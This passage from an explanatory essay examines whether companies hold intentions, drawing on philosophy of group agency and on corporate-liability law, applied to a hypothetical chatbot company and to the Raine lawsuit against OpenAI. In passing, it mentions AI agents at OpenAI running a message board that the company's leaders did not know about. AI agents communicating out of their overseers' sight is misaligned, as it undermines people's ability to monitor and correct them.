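The argument is also much weaker where one person makes the final decisions. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, distinguishes groups that authorise a spokesperson from groups that construct a voice through their procedures. If everyone treats the chief executive's judgment as the company's, the company's views will be as consistent as the chief executive's, and the voting puzzle gives no reason to attribute a separate mind to the company. The puzzle matters more for a board, or for a company bound by rules its earlier leaders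 made.

### Predicting what a company will do

Outsiders rarely see a company's votes, but they can see much of what it does, and one theory of intention is built on such observations. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways to predict how something will behave. The first uses physics, which is needed to predict what an alarm clock will do if someone pumps it full of liquid helium. The second assumes that the thing works as designed, which is enough to predict when the clock will ring. The third treats the thing as a rational agent, and is the practical method for people and chess computers. One works out what the agent ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will act accordingly.

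Dennett called this last method the intentional stance. He argued that anything whose behaviour it reliably predicts, over a wide range of cases, really does have beliefs and desires. This doesn't include objects such as lecterns, because the method must improve our predictions. Someone could correctly predict that a lectern will stay put by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there, but everyone already knew that it would do nothing.

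Velasquez thought that companies have intentions only in the sense that a thermostat does. For Dennett, a thermostat differs from a person in degree. A simple thermostat could also control the water level in a tank, so there is little reason to say that it has beliefs about heat in particular. But engineers could give it a camera to spot people shivering, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. The more they added, the harder it would become to describe the device as anything except a system for keeping a particular room warm. A large company is very different from the simple thermostat, because it gathers information from thousands of people and can change its methods completely.

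Dennett also answered the objection that such descriptions are only a convenience for observers who don't know the details. He imagined Martians who could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he phones in an order for 500 General Motors shares. The Martians would still miss something real if they didn't see that countless other movements, including other people's, would have placed the same order. Similarly, a company's launch may not depend on which engineer types the command or which manager sends the email. An observer who recorded all these details could still fail to notice that the launch would have happened even if those details had been different.

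Tollefsen (2002), in *Collective intentionality and the social sciences*, argued that certain groups are literally intentional agents. For example, if fuel prices rise, one can predict that Ford will discount its large vehicles because it wants to avoid losses and believes that fewer people will buy them. One can make this prediction without knowing the name of any Ford executive. *Interpreting Organizations* adds that an organisation has a "rational point of view", from which it deliberates and can be responsible for what it does.

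The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that false theories sometimes predict well, so successful prediction does not prove that a company has an intention. It is more useful to ask whether the intention predicts the company's conduct better than rival explanations do. Suppose the chatbot company's test reports go unread before one launch after another. The reports may be getting lost, the product head may be ignoring them, or the company may aim to launch on time whatever the testers find. If the reports are getting lost, staff should start fixing flaws once everyone involved in a launch receives a copy. If the product head is the obstacle, they should start when that person leaves. If staff instead label every flaw "minor" and the next product head also launches on schedule, only the company's supposed aim has predicted what happened.

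A more serious rival explanation is that each employee just wants a bonus. That would also lead to launches on schedule and neglected reports, without assuming that the company has any aim. The two explanations differ on what would happen if the bonuses stopped working. If launches began to slip and the company found another way to keep them on time, such as promoting only managers who launch on time, bonuses alone would not explain the change.

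Pettit holds that an agent must have this kind of flexibility. He describes strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child. They act together and share an intention, but nothing about the group determines what it would have done if there had been a life raft, or if the child had been stuck on a crumbling cliff. A company, by contrast, has standing procedures for deciding what to do when circumstances change, and it can keep pursuing a goal after many of its people have left.

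### Intentions without consciousness

The most natural objection is that a company is not aware of anything. OpenAI feels nothing when a launch goes badly, though Altman may. If intending something means having it consciously in mind, as the Model Penal Code's definition of purpose suggests, then a company cannot intend anything.

Most defenders of corporate intentions accept that companies are not conscious. In *What is it like to be a group agent?* (2018), List argued tentatively that they are not, using a theory that ties consciousness to how closely a system integrates information. The people in a company exchange far less information with one another than the parts of each person's brain do. But defenders deny that intentions need consciousness, since people have many intentions they aren't thinking about. Someone who plans to retire at 60 still has that intention when asleep, and it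 explains why money leaves their bank account every month.

This reply is only partly convincing, because the sleeper will wake up and can then think consciously about the plan, which a company can never do. The reply works better if intention means a settled aim that guides action than if it means a state of mind that somebody experiences. The difference matters a great deal for blame, because a company cannot feel guilt or dread punishment. A person who says that a company "meant to" ignore its testers should therefore not direct at it the outrage that would fit a human being who did so knowingly.

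Some philosophers think groups can accept claims but not believe them. People can accept a claim for a practical purpose, as a lawyer accepts a client's innocence, but they cannot simply choose to believe it. Anthropic accepted a claim in this sense when it chose to treat its latest models as a biological danger without being sure that they are one. Acceptance is enough for planning, and therefore probably for intention. But quoting Anthropic's precaution as proof that the company *knew* its models were that dangerous would be misleading.

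### Companies that contradict themselves

The intentional stance assumes a rational agent, and List and Pettit attribute a separate mind to a group because it keeps its views consistent, which many companies do not. For example, OpenAI's two accounts of the Hugging Face breach differ on whether early signals "should have" or only "could have" triggered an earlier response, and it is hard to say which OpenAI believed. A company whose safety policy, budget and bonuses conflict with one another may have no intentions about safety.

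People contradict themselves too, and nobody concludes that they have no minds. Dennett held that when someone deceives themselves or seems to believe two opposite things, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe. Their other beliefs are unaffected. Similarly, a company could have a clear aim to launch in May and no settled view on whether the product is safe.

Rovane (2014) goes further and argues that rational unity, in a person or a group, is always the product of effort. It can exist within part of a person or across a group, so there is no reason to expect it to match a company's legal boundaries. At OpenAI, the staff who investigated the alert of 27 June knew about the agents' message board, while the leaders who handled the outage in July did not. On Rovane's approach, each of these teams might have had a coherent point of view even if OpenAI as a whole did not have one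 about the message board.

What people do after noticing a contradiction is therefore evidence of the company's intent. If managers learn that the bonuses undermine the safety policy and change one of them, they are reconciling the company's aims, which is what gives it a point of view. If they leave both in place for years, the policy begins to seem meant for show, and the bonuses become better evidence of what the company intends.

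A problem with this view is that a company could escape the charge of bad intentions by being too disorganised to have any. A critic would then have to accuse the company of carelessness instead, or blame the individuals who preferred the disorder.

### Blaming the company and its people

Individualists worry that attributing intentions to companies lets guilty people escape blame, as happened at National Semiconductor. But people still have their own intentions when their company has one. Even if Gulf joined a cartel intentionally, an executive who took a bribe to vote for joining is still corrupt.

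On Pettit's account, individuals also remain responsible because they sustain a company only by knowingly playing their parts and letting others play theirs, whereas ants keep a colony going by more or less automatic behaviour. People can do this without wanting the results. A climber who goes up a mountain despite foreseeing that it will damage their health damages it knowingly without aiming to. An employee who helps to launch a product they know to be dangerous is in much the same position.

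Pettit separates this from the question of whether the person had a reasonable alternative. Someone who would go hungry without the job takes part knowingly but not voluntarily. A chief executive with a fortune in shares could refuse or resign, and so has a much weaker excuse. Under this theory, one can therefore blame the company and still distinguish between the people in it.

This view may also explain cases that individualists struggle with, such as 50 employees who each skip a small check and together create a 9.5% chance of a serious flaw. The company took a large risk even though no individual did. That does not make the flaw intentional, because nothing yet suggests that the company would have resisted an attempt to restore the checks. If it did resist at repeated launches, it would be more plausible to accuse the company of intent, and also to accuse the managers who noticed.

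A prosecutor with limited time may still accept a fine from the company and close the case without pursuing any individuals, whatever philosophers have shown about shared blame. The individualists are right to object to that, but they are objecting to the prosecutor's choice. A company could have intentions even if people often misuse the idea.

### Whose plan is it?

Rönnegard compared a company's decision procedure to a computer program. Executives write the procedure, so the aims in it may simply be theirs. Anyone following a car can predict that it will stop at red lights and speed up on an empty road without thinking the car has intentions, because they are really predicting what the driver will do. Similarly, people who predict that Ford will cut its prices may be predicting what Ford's executives will do, even if they don't know who the executives are.

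The comparison with a car and its driver works when someone still controls the company's structure. If the executive who designed the launch bonuses wanted staff to ignore the testers, and could still abolish the bonuses, then attributing an intention to the company adds nothing to a description of the executive's intention. But structures also come from many people with different purposes. One manager introduces a bonus to reward hard work, another shortens the test reports to save time, and a third lets product heads decide which flaws are minor. Together, these changes can prevent everyone who might stop a launch from learning about dangerous flaws, although none of the three managers planned this and two of them may have left.

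An individualist can answer that the current employees still choose to follow the rules. That is true, and it explains how the company acts, but it explains less well why the company keeps acting the same way when its employees change. To explain that, the individualist has to describe what anyone in those jobs would probably do, given the rules and rewards that come with them. That description is mostly about the organisation, and the disagreement over whether to call the organisation's direction an "intention" is then quite small.

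So the best evidence for a company's own intention would be an aim that outlasted the people who introduced it, or that survived their attempts to change it. There have been few chances to look for such an aim at frontier AI companies. Zuckerberg has run Meta, and Amodei has run Anthropic, since each company began. Altman has led OpenAI since 2019, apart from a few days in November 2023. Two interim chief executives served during those days, but neither stayed long enough to show whether OpenAI would have behaved differently without Altman.

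## How courts attribute intent and knowledge to a company

A court trying a company for fraud needs a rule for deciding whose intent and knowledge count as the company's. Lawyers call this a rule of attribution. These rules differ between countries, and between areas of law within one country, so the same facts can make a company guilty in one court but not in another.

Suppose a tester at the chatbot company knows that the chatbot recommends dangerous doses of medicine after long conversations, but believes that only adults use it. A product manager knows that many children use it, but doesn't know about the flaw. A vice-president who knows neither fact approves the release, and a child who follows the chatbot's advice ends up in hospital. Under some rules, the company knew that it was exposing children to a dangerous flaw, even though no individual there knew this.

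### One guilty employee is enough

Federal courts in the United States use vicarious liability, the broadest of the established rules. A company commits a crime if any employee commits it within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. The leading case is *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), in which two traffic managers had given sugar shippers illegal rebates. The railroad objected that a fine would punish its innocent shareholders. Velasquez later made a similar argument about punishing companies in general. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction, ruling that companies may be "charged with the knowledge and purposes of their agents" (quoted in *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*) as long as the agents act within their authority.

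A company may be guilty even if the employee was junior and the company had given orders against the crime. In 1972 a federal appeals court upheld a conviction of Hilton Hotels because a purchasing agent in Portland, Oregon, had threatened to stop buying from a supplier that would not pay into a fund to attract conventions to the city. The agent's manager had twice told him not to take part. A conviction under this rule may therefore show what one employee wanted but almost nothing about the company's aims. The rule also gives prosecutors wide discretion, because they could charge many large companies and have to choose which ones to pursue.

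The rule is too narrow when no single employee has the whole guilty state of mind. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* points out that managers could exploit this by dividing their staff into units so that nobody learned enough to be guilty. Knowledge can also be divided without a plan, as when news of the agents' message board did not reach OpenAI's leaders.

### The directing mind

English judges took nearly the opposite approach. For crimes that require a guilty mind, they traditionally convicted a company only if someone who was its "directing mind and will", usually a director or senior officer, had that state of mind. According to Mondaq's *Reforming corporate criminal liability*, this could also be someone to whom the board had delegated "full discretion to act independently of instructions from them".

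The rule comes from *Tesco Supermarkets v. Nattrass* (1972). A Tesco shop advertised washing powder at a reduced price, ran out of the reduced-price packets and put full-price ones on the shelf. The shop's manager had failed to check. Tesco had a defence if it had taken proper care and the offence was the fault of "another person". The House of Lords accepted that the manager was another person because he ran one of hundreds of shops under instructions from his superiors, so it did not attribute his carelessness to Tesco.

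This makes small companies much easier to convict than large ones. In a firm with one shop, the owner would probably have been checking the shelves and would also have been the directing mind. In a company like Tesco, the managers who run each shop are too junior to count as the directing mind, and the senior executives who do qualify are too removed from the shops to know what happened.

The Privy Council, a London court that then heard appeals from New Zealand, loosened the rule in *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia v. Securities Commission* (1995). Two of Meridian's investment managers had secretly used its funds to buy a large stake in a listed company. New Zealand law required a buyer to disclose such a stake as soon as it knew it had one, but Meridian's board did not know about the purchase. Lord Hoffmann held that a court should ask whose knowledge was meant to count as the company's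 under the particular statute. A law designed to force quick disclosure would achieve little if a company could wait for its board to find out, so he treated the knowledge of the manager who made the purchase as Meridian's.

Lord Hoffmann's approach is more sensible because it fits the rule to the law's purpose, but it is also less predictable. Statutes seldom specify whose knowledge matters, so a company may not learn which employees' knowledge counts as its own until a judge decides.

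In serious criminal cases, English judges mostly kept to the narrow version. The Serious Fraud Office (SFO) charged Barclays over the way it raised money from Qatari investors during the 2008 financial crisis, alleging that executives had disguised extra fees as payments for advice. A judge dismissed the charges against the bank in 2018, and the High Court refused to revive them. Taylor Wessing's *Law Commission paper on corporate criminal responsibility* (2023) summarises the result: on the facts of the case, not even the chief executive and the chief finance officer were directing minds of Barclays. The board had kept the final say over the fundraising for itself and one of its committees, so the two men lacked full discretion over the deal. (Courts later acquitted the executives whom the SFO put on trial.)

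Under this reasoning, internal checks on an AI company's chief executive could make it harder to convict the company over a dangerous release, even though they make such a release less likely. A defence lawyer could argue that OpenAI's chief executive lacks full discretion over releases because the board and its safety committee can stop them. At Anthropic, the lawyer could point to the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose approval the chief executive also needs.

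### Any senior manager

The UK Parliament has since made it much easier for prosecutors to hold companies criminally liable. The Law Commission, the official body that reviews English law, had set out options for reform in *Corporate Criminal Liability* (2022). From 26 December 2023, a company was guilty of fraud, bribery and certain other economic crimes if a senior manager committed them while acting within the scope of their authority. HSF Kramer's *Corporate criminal liability* explains that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 extended this rule to all criminal offences. The extension, in section 250, came into force on 29 June 2026.

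A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in deciding how the whole organisation, or a substantial part of it, conducts its activities, or who actually manages those activities. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) stresses that this depends on a person's real influence over decisions, not their title or place in the reporting lines. This is close to a test of real authority, whereas the Barclays judges concentrated on formal authority. An AI company's head of product could easily qualify without sitting on the board, and so could a research leader who decides how the company trains its models.

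The prosecution doesn't have to show that anyone else in the company authorised the crime or knew about it, and apparent authority is enough. Prosecutors can still use the old directing-mind test where it suits them better. Hargreaves (2026) warns in *Section 250* that good compliance procedures are no defence. A company may even be guilty of a crime that its own manager committed against it, which is hard to reconcile with treating the manager's intention as the company's.

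But the rule requires one senior person to be guilty. If three senior managers each know only a third of the facts the offence requires, none of them has committed it, so the company hasn't either.

### Adding up what employees know

US judges have occasionally closed this gap by adding together what different employees know. The standard case, *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), concerned a law that required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000. The bank did not report 31 withdrawals above that amount by a customer, James McDonough. According to Quimbee's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A*, he presented two to four cheques at once each time, each for less than $10,000.

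The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, another knew a second part and another a third, the bank knew all of it. The jury convicted, and the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, approved the instruction. The judges reasoned that companies divide knowledge among their staff and should not be able to plead ignorance because of how they divided it.

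Lawyers still cite the case often, but courts rarely use the doctrine. Covington's *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026) says it appears only "sporadically" in the case law. The doctrine may not have been needed even in 1987. Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein argued in *The Mythology of Aggregate Corporate Knowledge* (1997) that in the cases usually cited for it, the companies had avoided learning the truth, which the law already treats as a form of knowledge.

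The bank's crime also had to be wilful. The jury could find wilfulness if an employee had wilfully failed to file a report or if, in the words of LexPlug's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A*, there was "flagrant organizational indifference" to the bank's legal obligations. The judges did not infer wilfulness by adding up facts. The indifference test is an early version of the idea that a company can be guilty because of how it operates.

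Facts known to different employees can be combined in this way because they are about the same world. If the tester knows that the chatbot has a flaw and the product manager knows that children use it, both facts are true, and someone with access to both people could write them on one page. Intentions do not combine like this. Suppose the tester intends to report flaws accurately, the product manager to attract users, and the vice-president to launch on time. If all three succeed, the company launches a popular chatbot on schedule with a well-documented flaw, but none of them intends to hurt a child, and combining their intentions does not create that intent.

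Recklessness has the same difficulty, since it means consciously disregarding a risk. The danger to children is apparent only to someone who puts the two facts together, and no one did. A court that adds up facts can attribute to the company everything its employees knew. But if it also attributes a conclusion that none of them drew, it is judging the company by what they ought to have worked out, which is the standard for negligence.

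In *United States v. LBS Bank-New York, Inc.* (1990), a case about a bank convicted of conspiring to defraud the government, Judge DuBois accepted that a court can aggregate employees' knowledge but not their specific intent. In 2010 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., went further in *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation*, a civil case about false claims for government money. It rejected collective knowledge as a way to prove that a company knowingly made a false claim, because courts would otherwise punish companies for facts that no employee had put together.

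### Securities fraud

The question comes up most often in lawsuits by investors. To win a federal securities fraud claim, investors must prove scienter, which means the defendant intended to deceive or, in most courts, was at least extremely reckless about the truth. Since 1995 they have also had to describe facts that support a "strong inference" of scienter before they can access the company's internal documents. At that stage, an investor may know that a company's statement was false without knowing who wrote it.

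Most appeals courts will not combine one employee's false statement with another's knowledge of the truth. In *Southland Securities v. INSpire Insurance Solutions* (2004), the Fifth Circuit looked for scienter in the people who made the statement, ordered or approved it, or supplied information for it. If the chatbot company's vice-president told investors that the product was safe for children and believed it, the tester's unread report would not make the statement fraudulent. The statement might be fraudulent if the tester had knowingly supplied a false summary for the vice-president to use.

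Some judges have been more flexible about whether investors must name the guilty person. In *Makor Issues & Rights v. Tellabs* (2008), Judge Richard Posner imagined General Motors announcing that it had sold a million SUVs in a year when it had sold none. Investors could infer fraud without knowing who was responsible, because officials senior enough to approve such an announcement must have known that it was false. The Second Circuit took a similar view the same year in *Teamsters Local 445 v. Dynex Capital*. Both courts accepted that a guilty person must exist, even if investors could not yet identify them, rather than adding up what innocent people knew.

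The SUV example also shows why AI companies could be hard to sue in this way. An executive could not miss a sales figure of zero, but can be innocently wrong in claiming that a model is "safe", because that claim rests on many tests and a good deal of judgment.

### Corporate culture

Australia's 1995 Criminal Code allows a prosecutor to use a company's culture to prove its guilty mind. When an offence requires intention, knowledge or recklessness, the prosecutor must show that the company expressly or tacitly authorised or permitted the offence. The prosecutor can do this by proving that the board or a senior manager authorised or permitted it, that the company had a culture that "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to non-compliance" with the law, or that the company failed to create a culture that required compliance.

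The Code defines corporate culture as an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice, either across the company or in the part of it where the offence occurred. A court can consider whether a senior manager had authorised similar offences before, and whether the employee reasonably expected a senior manager to approve this one. A prosecutor could use the chatbot company's bonuses and neglected test reports as evidence of its culture, even if its written safety policy was excellent.

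Prosecutors have hardly used these provisions. Parliament excluded them from some of the most important statutes on corporate wrongdoing, under which a court still has to find one officer, employee or agent with the required state of mind. "Culture" is also vague. A large company has many teams with different habits, and a defence lawyer can usually find one that behaved well. Failure to create a culture of compliance is even weaker evidence of intent because it sounds like carelessness, yet the provisions allow a court to attribute intention to a company on that basis.

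### Bant's recipe for a cake

Elise Bant, a law professor at the University of Western Australia, has proposed a more precise idea, which she calls systems intentionality. Bant (2025), in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, argues that because companies have no natural minds, they can act with purpose only through systems of conduct, policies and practices. On her account, the systems a company actually uses both reveal its state of mind and constitute it, so a court would not have to find a guilty employee before attributing intent to the company.

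Her usual example is a cook who follows a recipe. An observer can tell that the cook means to bake a cake without reading the cook's mind. This is still true if a machine beats the eggs, or if a helper does so while secretly hoping the cake will fail. Similarly, when employees carry out a company's standard procedure, a court can often ignore what each of them privately wanted.

Suppose the cook claims to be following a cake recipe but keeps producing pancakes. One batch might be a mistake, but if the cook repeatedly leaves out the same steps and never corrects this, the natural conclusion is that the cook means to make pancakes. Bant would apply the same reasoning to the steps a company leaves out, its default settings and its response when something goes wrong. A company that used a harmful system would have to prove that the harm was a mistake, for example by showing that a reliable machine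 had broken down.

She distinguishes general from specific intention. On her theory, a company that uses a system always intends the conduct the system produces, because nobody coordinates people and machines in that way by accident. It may also intend a particular result, depending on the system's features. She also holds that the company knows whatever it needs to know to make the system work. The chatbot company certainly intends to launch on schedule. Whether it intends to launch regardless of what testers find would depend on how its process deals with their reports and what it did after earlier injuries.

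This legal theory is the closest to the philosophers' claim that a company can be a group agent, and it shares a weakness with that claim. The answer depends heavily on how broadly a court describes the system. The same conduct may be described as "a process for launching chatbots", which sounds innocent, or as "a process for launching chatbots without reading safety reports", which sounds guilty. Bant accepts that a court must choose a level of generality that suits the legal issue, but two judges could reasonably choose differently. Putting the burden of proof on the company would be a serious step in a criminal trial, where the prosecution normally has to prove intent. The theory is strongest when the conduct is repeated and weak when there is only a single launch.

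### What the High Court of Australia decided

The idea reached Australia's highest court in *Productivity Partners v. Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), a case about Captain Cook College, which sold online vocational courses. The government paid students' fees and recovered the money, plus a 20% loan fee, through the tax system once the students earned enough. The college paid agents to recruit students, and some agents signed up people who didn't understand what they were enrolling in or had no realistic chance of completing a course.

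The college had two main safeguards. Its own staff phoned applicants to check that the course suited them, and before fees became due, it withdrew students who had never taken part. It dropped both on 7 September 2015, after enrolments fell. InDaily's *‘Game-changer’ ruling to hit dodgy business tactics* (2024) reports that recruiters had complained about losing money because of the checks, and that the college's profits rose from $326,000 to $18.9 million. Many people ended up with large debts for courses they never started.

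The commission accused the college of "unconscionable" conduct, which Australian consumer law prohibits. The college appealed, arguing partly that it had not intended the risks to come about. All seven High Court judges rejected the appeal, but they gave six separate sets of reasons, and only some used Bant's theory.

Justice Michelle Gordon adopted it expressly, writing that "corporations 'think' and act through systems". Justice James Edelman developed a related approach, which he called systems liability. Both found that the college had acted knowingly and intentionally. Edelman described a system built with the authority of senior people who control the company, while Gordon accepted that a system may develop "organically as a practice". If employees habitually ignored test reports without approval from anyone senior, their conduct would fit Gordon's approach more easily than Edelman's.

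Scholars disagree over how many other judges supported Gordon's analysis. Cheong, in *Corporate Systems Liability and English Attribution Doctrine*, counts Justices Simon Steward and Robert Beech-Jones as supporters. Bant herself says only that they "arguably" endorsed it, and describes the court's endorsement as necessarily partial. Neither scholar lists Chief Justice Stephen Gageler or Justices Jacqueline Gleeson and Jayne Jagot as supporters.

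Gageler and Jagot reached the same result in a more ordinary way. In their joint reasons (reproduced at length in barnoldlaw, *Unconscionability and Accountability*, 2024), they relied on the trial judge's findings that the college changed its process to win back market share and knew that it would probably enroll more unsuitable students. They thought the argument about intention depended on an incomplete description of the facts.

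One High Court judge adopted the theory that corporations think and act through their systems, another endorsed something similar and two more probably supported it. Pursuit's *The game is up for corporate fraudsters* therefore exaggerated when it wrote that the Court "found" this. The case was also civil, with financial penalties instead of convictions. Two days after the judgment, Bant (2024) argued in *HCA on unconscionable conduct and accessory liability* that Gordon and Edelman had written in terms general enough for criminal law as well. Another court could apply their reasons to criminal law, but the High Court has not yet done so.

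The older approach also appears in the same case. The commission pursued the college's parent company too, and the parent's liability depended on one man, Blake Wills, its chief operating officer and for a few months the college's acting chief executive. Wills argued that he had not known the conduct was unconscionable. Gageler and Jagot replied that knowing the essential facts was enough, because whether those facts amount to unconscionable conduct is a legal judgment. Under this reasoning, a sincere belief that the decision was acceptable would not protect an AI executive who knew that the company had dropped a safety check and what the check was for.

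### Diamantis and the jury

In *Corporate Criminal Minds* (2016), the American legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis proposed a different change to the rules. Jurors would infer a company's state of mind as they would a person's, from what it did and the surrounding circumstances. They would consider the company as a whole rather than each employee separately. He relied on cognitive science research suggesting that people already do this naturally when they talk about groups.

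In *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, Diamantis criticises the law for applying one doctrine to every mental state, including knowledge, and to companies of every size and industry. He worries that courts using this doctrine can treat companies as knowing something when they were only negligent in handling information. He would draw on social epistemology, the study of what groups know, because it has much more to offer here than the law of employment relationships.

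Diamantis's most relevant proposal here is in *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), which argues that a company should sometimes count as knowing what is on its servers and intending what its automated systems decide. He borrowed the philosophical idea that a notebook can be part of a person's mind if they rely on it as they would on memory. Without such a rule, he argued, a company could avoid liability by replacing employees with algorithms, since no employee would then have a guilty mind. The argument would clearly apply to an AI company that let a model read the test reports and recommend launches.

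These are proposals that no court has to follow. The first would give great weight to jurors' impressions, and a jury might easily infer malice from a company's wealth and a child's injury. A server can also hold millions of documents that nobody could be expected to read. Diamantis would limit the idea to systems that do some of the company's thinking, but lawyers would argue over which systems those are.

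### Managing agents in California

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, where a company's liability for punitive damages depends on how authority is divided inside it. If an employee carelessly injures someone, the company usually has to pay compensation, whatever its executives knew. To win punitive damages, which punish the defendant and can be much larger, the plaintiff must prove "oppression, fraud, or malice" by clear and convincing evidence under section 3294 of the state's Civil Code. Malice includes despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety, so the plaintiff doesn't have to prove that anyone wanted to cause harm.

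For companies, subsection (b) adds a requirement that only the conduct or knowledge of an officer, director or "managing agent" can meet. Such a person must have committed the wrong, authorised it in advance or ratified it afterwards, or must have known that an employee was unfit and kept employing them in conscious disregard of others' safety.

Most of the disputes are about who is a managing agent. In *White v. Ultramar* (1999), a manager responsible for eight convenience stores had fired an employee who testified for a former colleague at an unemployment hearing. Justice Chin wrote that some lower courts treated any supervisor who could hire and fire as a managing agent, while others required real discretion over company policy. The California Supreme Court chose the narrower reading and found that the manager still qualified. Gianelli and Barrio (2019) quote the court as limiting the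 term to employees with "substantial independent authority and judgment" in corporate decisions, so that their decisions ultimately determine corporate policy.

The same court later added in *Roby v. McKesson* (2009) that "corporate policy" means formal policies that affect a substantial part of the company and are likely to come to its leaders' attention. Lower courts have applied this unevenly, as lawyers at Horvitz & Levy complain. In *Mazik v. GEICO* (2019), an appeal court upheld $1 million in punitive damages against an insurer. According to AALRR (2019), the court took the view that an employee can be a managing agent if their systematic application of policies realistically determines the company's policy, even if the company has never formally adopted it.

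How a company divides authority can therefore settle a case. OpenAI's chief executive is an officer, so a plaintiff who proves that he approved a release in conscious disregard of a serious danger has met the requirement. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who interprets the company's safety policy and must approve its risk assessments, would very probably be a managing agent whatever their rank. A night-shift engineer who decides to let an experiment continue almost certainly would not be. The status of an employee who decides which flaws count as "minor" is less clear. If those decisions determine which problems delay a launch, a plaintiff could use *Mazik* to argue that the employee sets the policy.

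Plaintiffs may be unable to trace a warning through a large company's committees. In *Romo v. Ford Motor Company* (2002), a case about the collapsing roof of a Ford Bronco, a California appeal court held that they need not identify a particular officer or committee that acted with malice on a particular date. They must still show that the warning reached the people who made policy, but a court can infer this from evidence of what information the company had and how its management worked. The US Supreme Court later set the judgment aside so that the appeal court could reconsider the size of the award.

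A rule that depends on what senior people knew gives them a reason not to find out, and Delaware company law partly counteracts this. Under the *Caremark* decision (1996), shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf if they made no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks to the board, or if they consciously ignored the warnings it produced. These claims are very hard to win. But in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed one to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Food safety was central to the business, but the board had no committee for it and no regular process for hearing about it. Directors of an AI company who never asked about safety tests would be in a similar position. If they do ask, what they learn can later help prove that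 the company knew.

### The tester, the product manager and the vice-president

Suppose a statute makes it a crime to supply a product to children while knowing it is dangerous to them. For the California example, suppose also that an injured child's family sues for punitive damages.

| Rule | Whose state of mind counts | Likely result for the chatbot company |
|---|---|---|
| US vicarious liability | Any one employee acting within the job | Not guilty, because nobody knew both facts |
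| Directing mind (*Tesco*, *Barclays*) | The board, top officers and people with full discretion | Not guilty, because none of them knew either fact |
| *Meridian* | Whoever the statute is meant to cover | Not guilty, because the tester and the product manager each knew only half |
| Section 250 in the UK | A senior manager who commits the offence | Not guilty, because the vice-president lacked the knowledge |
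| Collective knowledge | All the employees together | Possibly guilty, because the company knew both facts |
| Australian corporate culture | The company, through its attitudes and practices | Guilty if its culture led to the offence, for example by discouraging staff from passing on reports |
| Systems intentionality | The company, through the systems it uses | Uncertain after one launch, but likely guilty if it keeps the same process after injuries |
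| Diamantis's proposals | The company as a whole, sometimes including its software | A jury could infer knowledge, especially if one automated system used both facts |
| California section 3294(b) | An officer, director or managing agent | Compensation if someone was careless, but no punitive damages |

The company is not liable under any rule that requires a guilty individual. This seems right if it was only bad luck that no one knew both facts, but much less so if the company had arranged its work to keep them apart. Most of the results could have been different if the tester had simply mentioned the flaw to the product manager, because one employee would then have known both facts. US prosecutors could argue that this employee had knowingly helped to supply the product. In England the company would probably still not be liable, unless the product manager was senior enough for section 250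 to apply.

If the vice-president had read both reports and approved the launch anyway, nearly all the rules would attribute the vice-president's state of mind to the company. The vice-president would probably count as a senior manager under UK law and a managing agent under California law, and would have consciously accepted the danger. The exception is the directing-mind test, under which the vice-president's knowledge might still not count as the company's if the board had kept the final say over launches.

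The vice-president might also have told staff to send up only flaws labelled "major", suspecting that the label kept bad news from reaching them. US courts treat this as knowledge if the person believed there was a high probability that a fact was true and deliberately avoided learning it, a test the Supreme Court set out in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). A vice-president who gave the instruction just to save time would not meet this test. The company's guilt could therefore depend on why one person gave the instruction, and a dated message explaining the reason might decide the case.

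Moving the decision to someone more junior would not reliably protect the company. If the vice-president let the product manager approve all launches, that authority might make the product manager a senior manager or managing agent. The company would be legally safer if the people who approve launches saw neither the test results nor the information about users. Of the current rules, only collective knowledge and the Australian provisions on corporate culture deal directly with that arrangement, and courts seldom use either.

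After the child's injury, someone would have to investigate, and the investigator would compare the tester's report with the product manager's figures. If a senior manager read the findings and approved another release without fixing the flaw, a prosecutor would no longer need to combine what different people knew.

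## What lawsuits have revealed about decisions at AI companies

When a family sues an AI company, the family's lawyers can demand internal messages and question executives under oath, which journalists cannot do. Most lawsuits over harm from chatbots have not reached that stage, so the public record consists mainly of complaints, in which plaintiffs set out what they hope to prove. A complaint may quote a company's own rules alongside things the plaintiffs only believe. Documents are better evidence than allegations, though someone still has to show who wrote and read them. When a witness testifies, the other side can ask questions. Judges and juries make findings after hearing both sides, and so far they have made few about what AI companies knew or intended.

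### The launch of GPT-4o

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Altman that August. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), they alleged that Altman had brought forward the 2024 launch of GPT-4o, the model their son used, to compete with Google, and that this "made proper safety testing impossible".

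The Raines' lawyers, Edelson PC, expanded the case in October with the *First Amended Complaint*. The family is suing Altman, three OpenAI companies, and ten employees and ten investors whom they intend to name once they learn who they are. The lawyers are sure that particular people approved the shortened tests but do not know who most of them were.

| What the Raines allege | What the complaint offers in support | What it could help to prove |
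|---|---|---|
| Altman moved the launch to 13 May 2024, a day before Google's event | No document or witness | Altman's purpose in choosing the date |
| Staff had one week for months of planned tests | News reports quoting employees | That the testers, and whoever set the date, knew the tests were short |
| Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time | No document or named witness | Altman's recklessness |
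| OpenAI loosened its rules on self-harm | OpenAI's published rules | What the people who approved the rules intended ChatGPT to do |
| OpenAI's data showed a sharp rise in users in crisis after May 2024 | The plaintiffs' "information and belief" | The knowledge of anyone who read the data |
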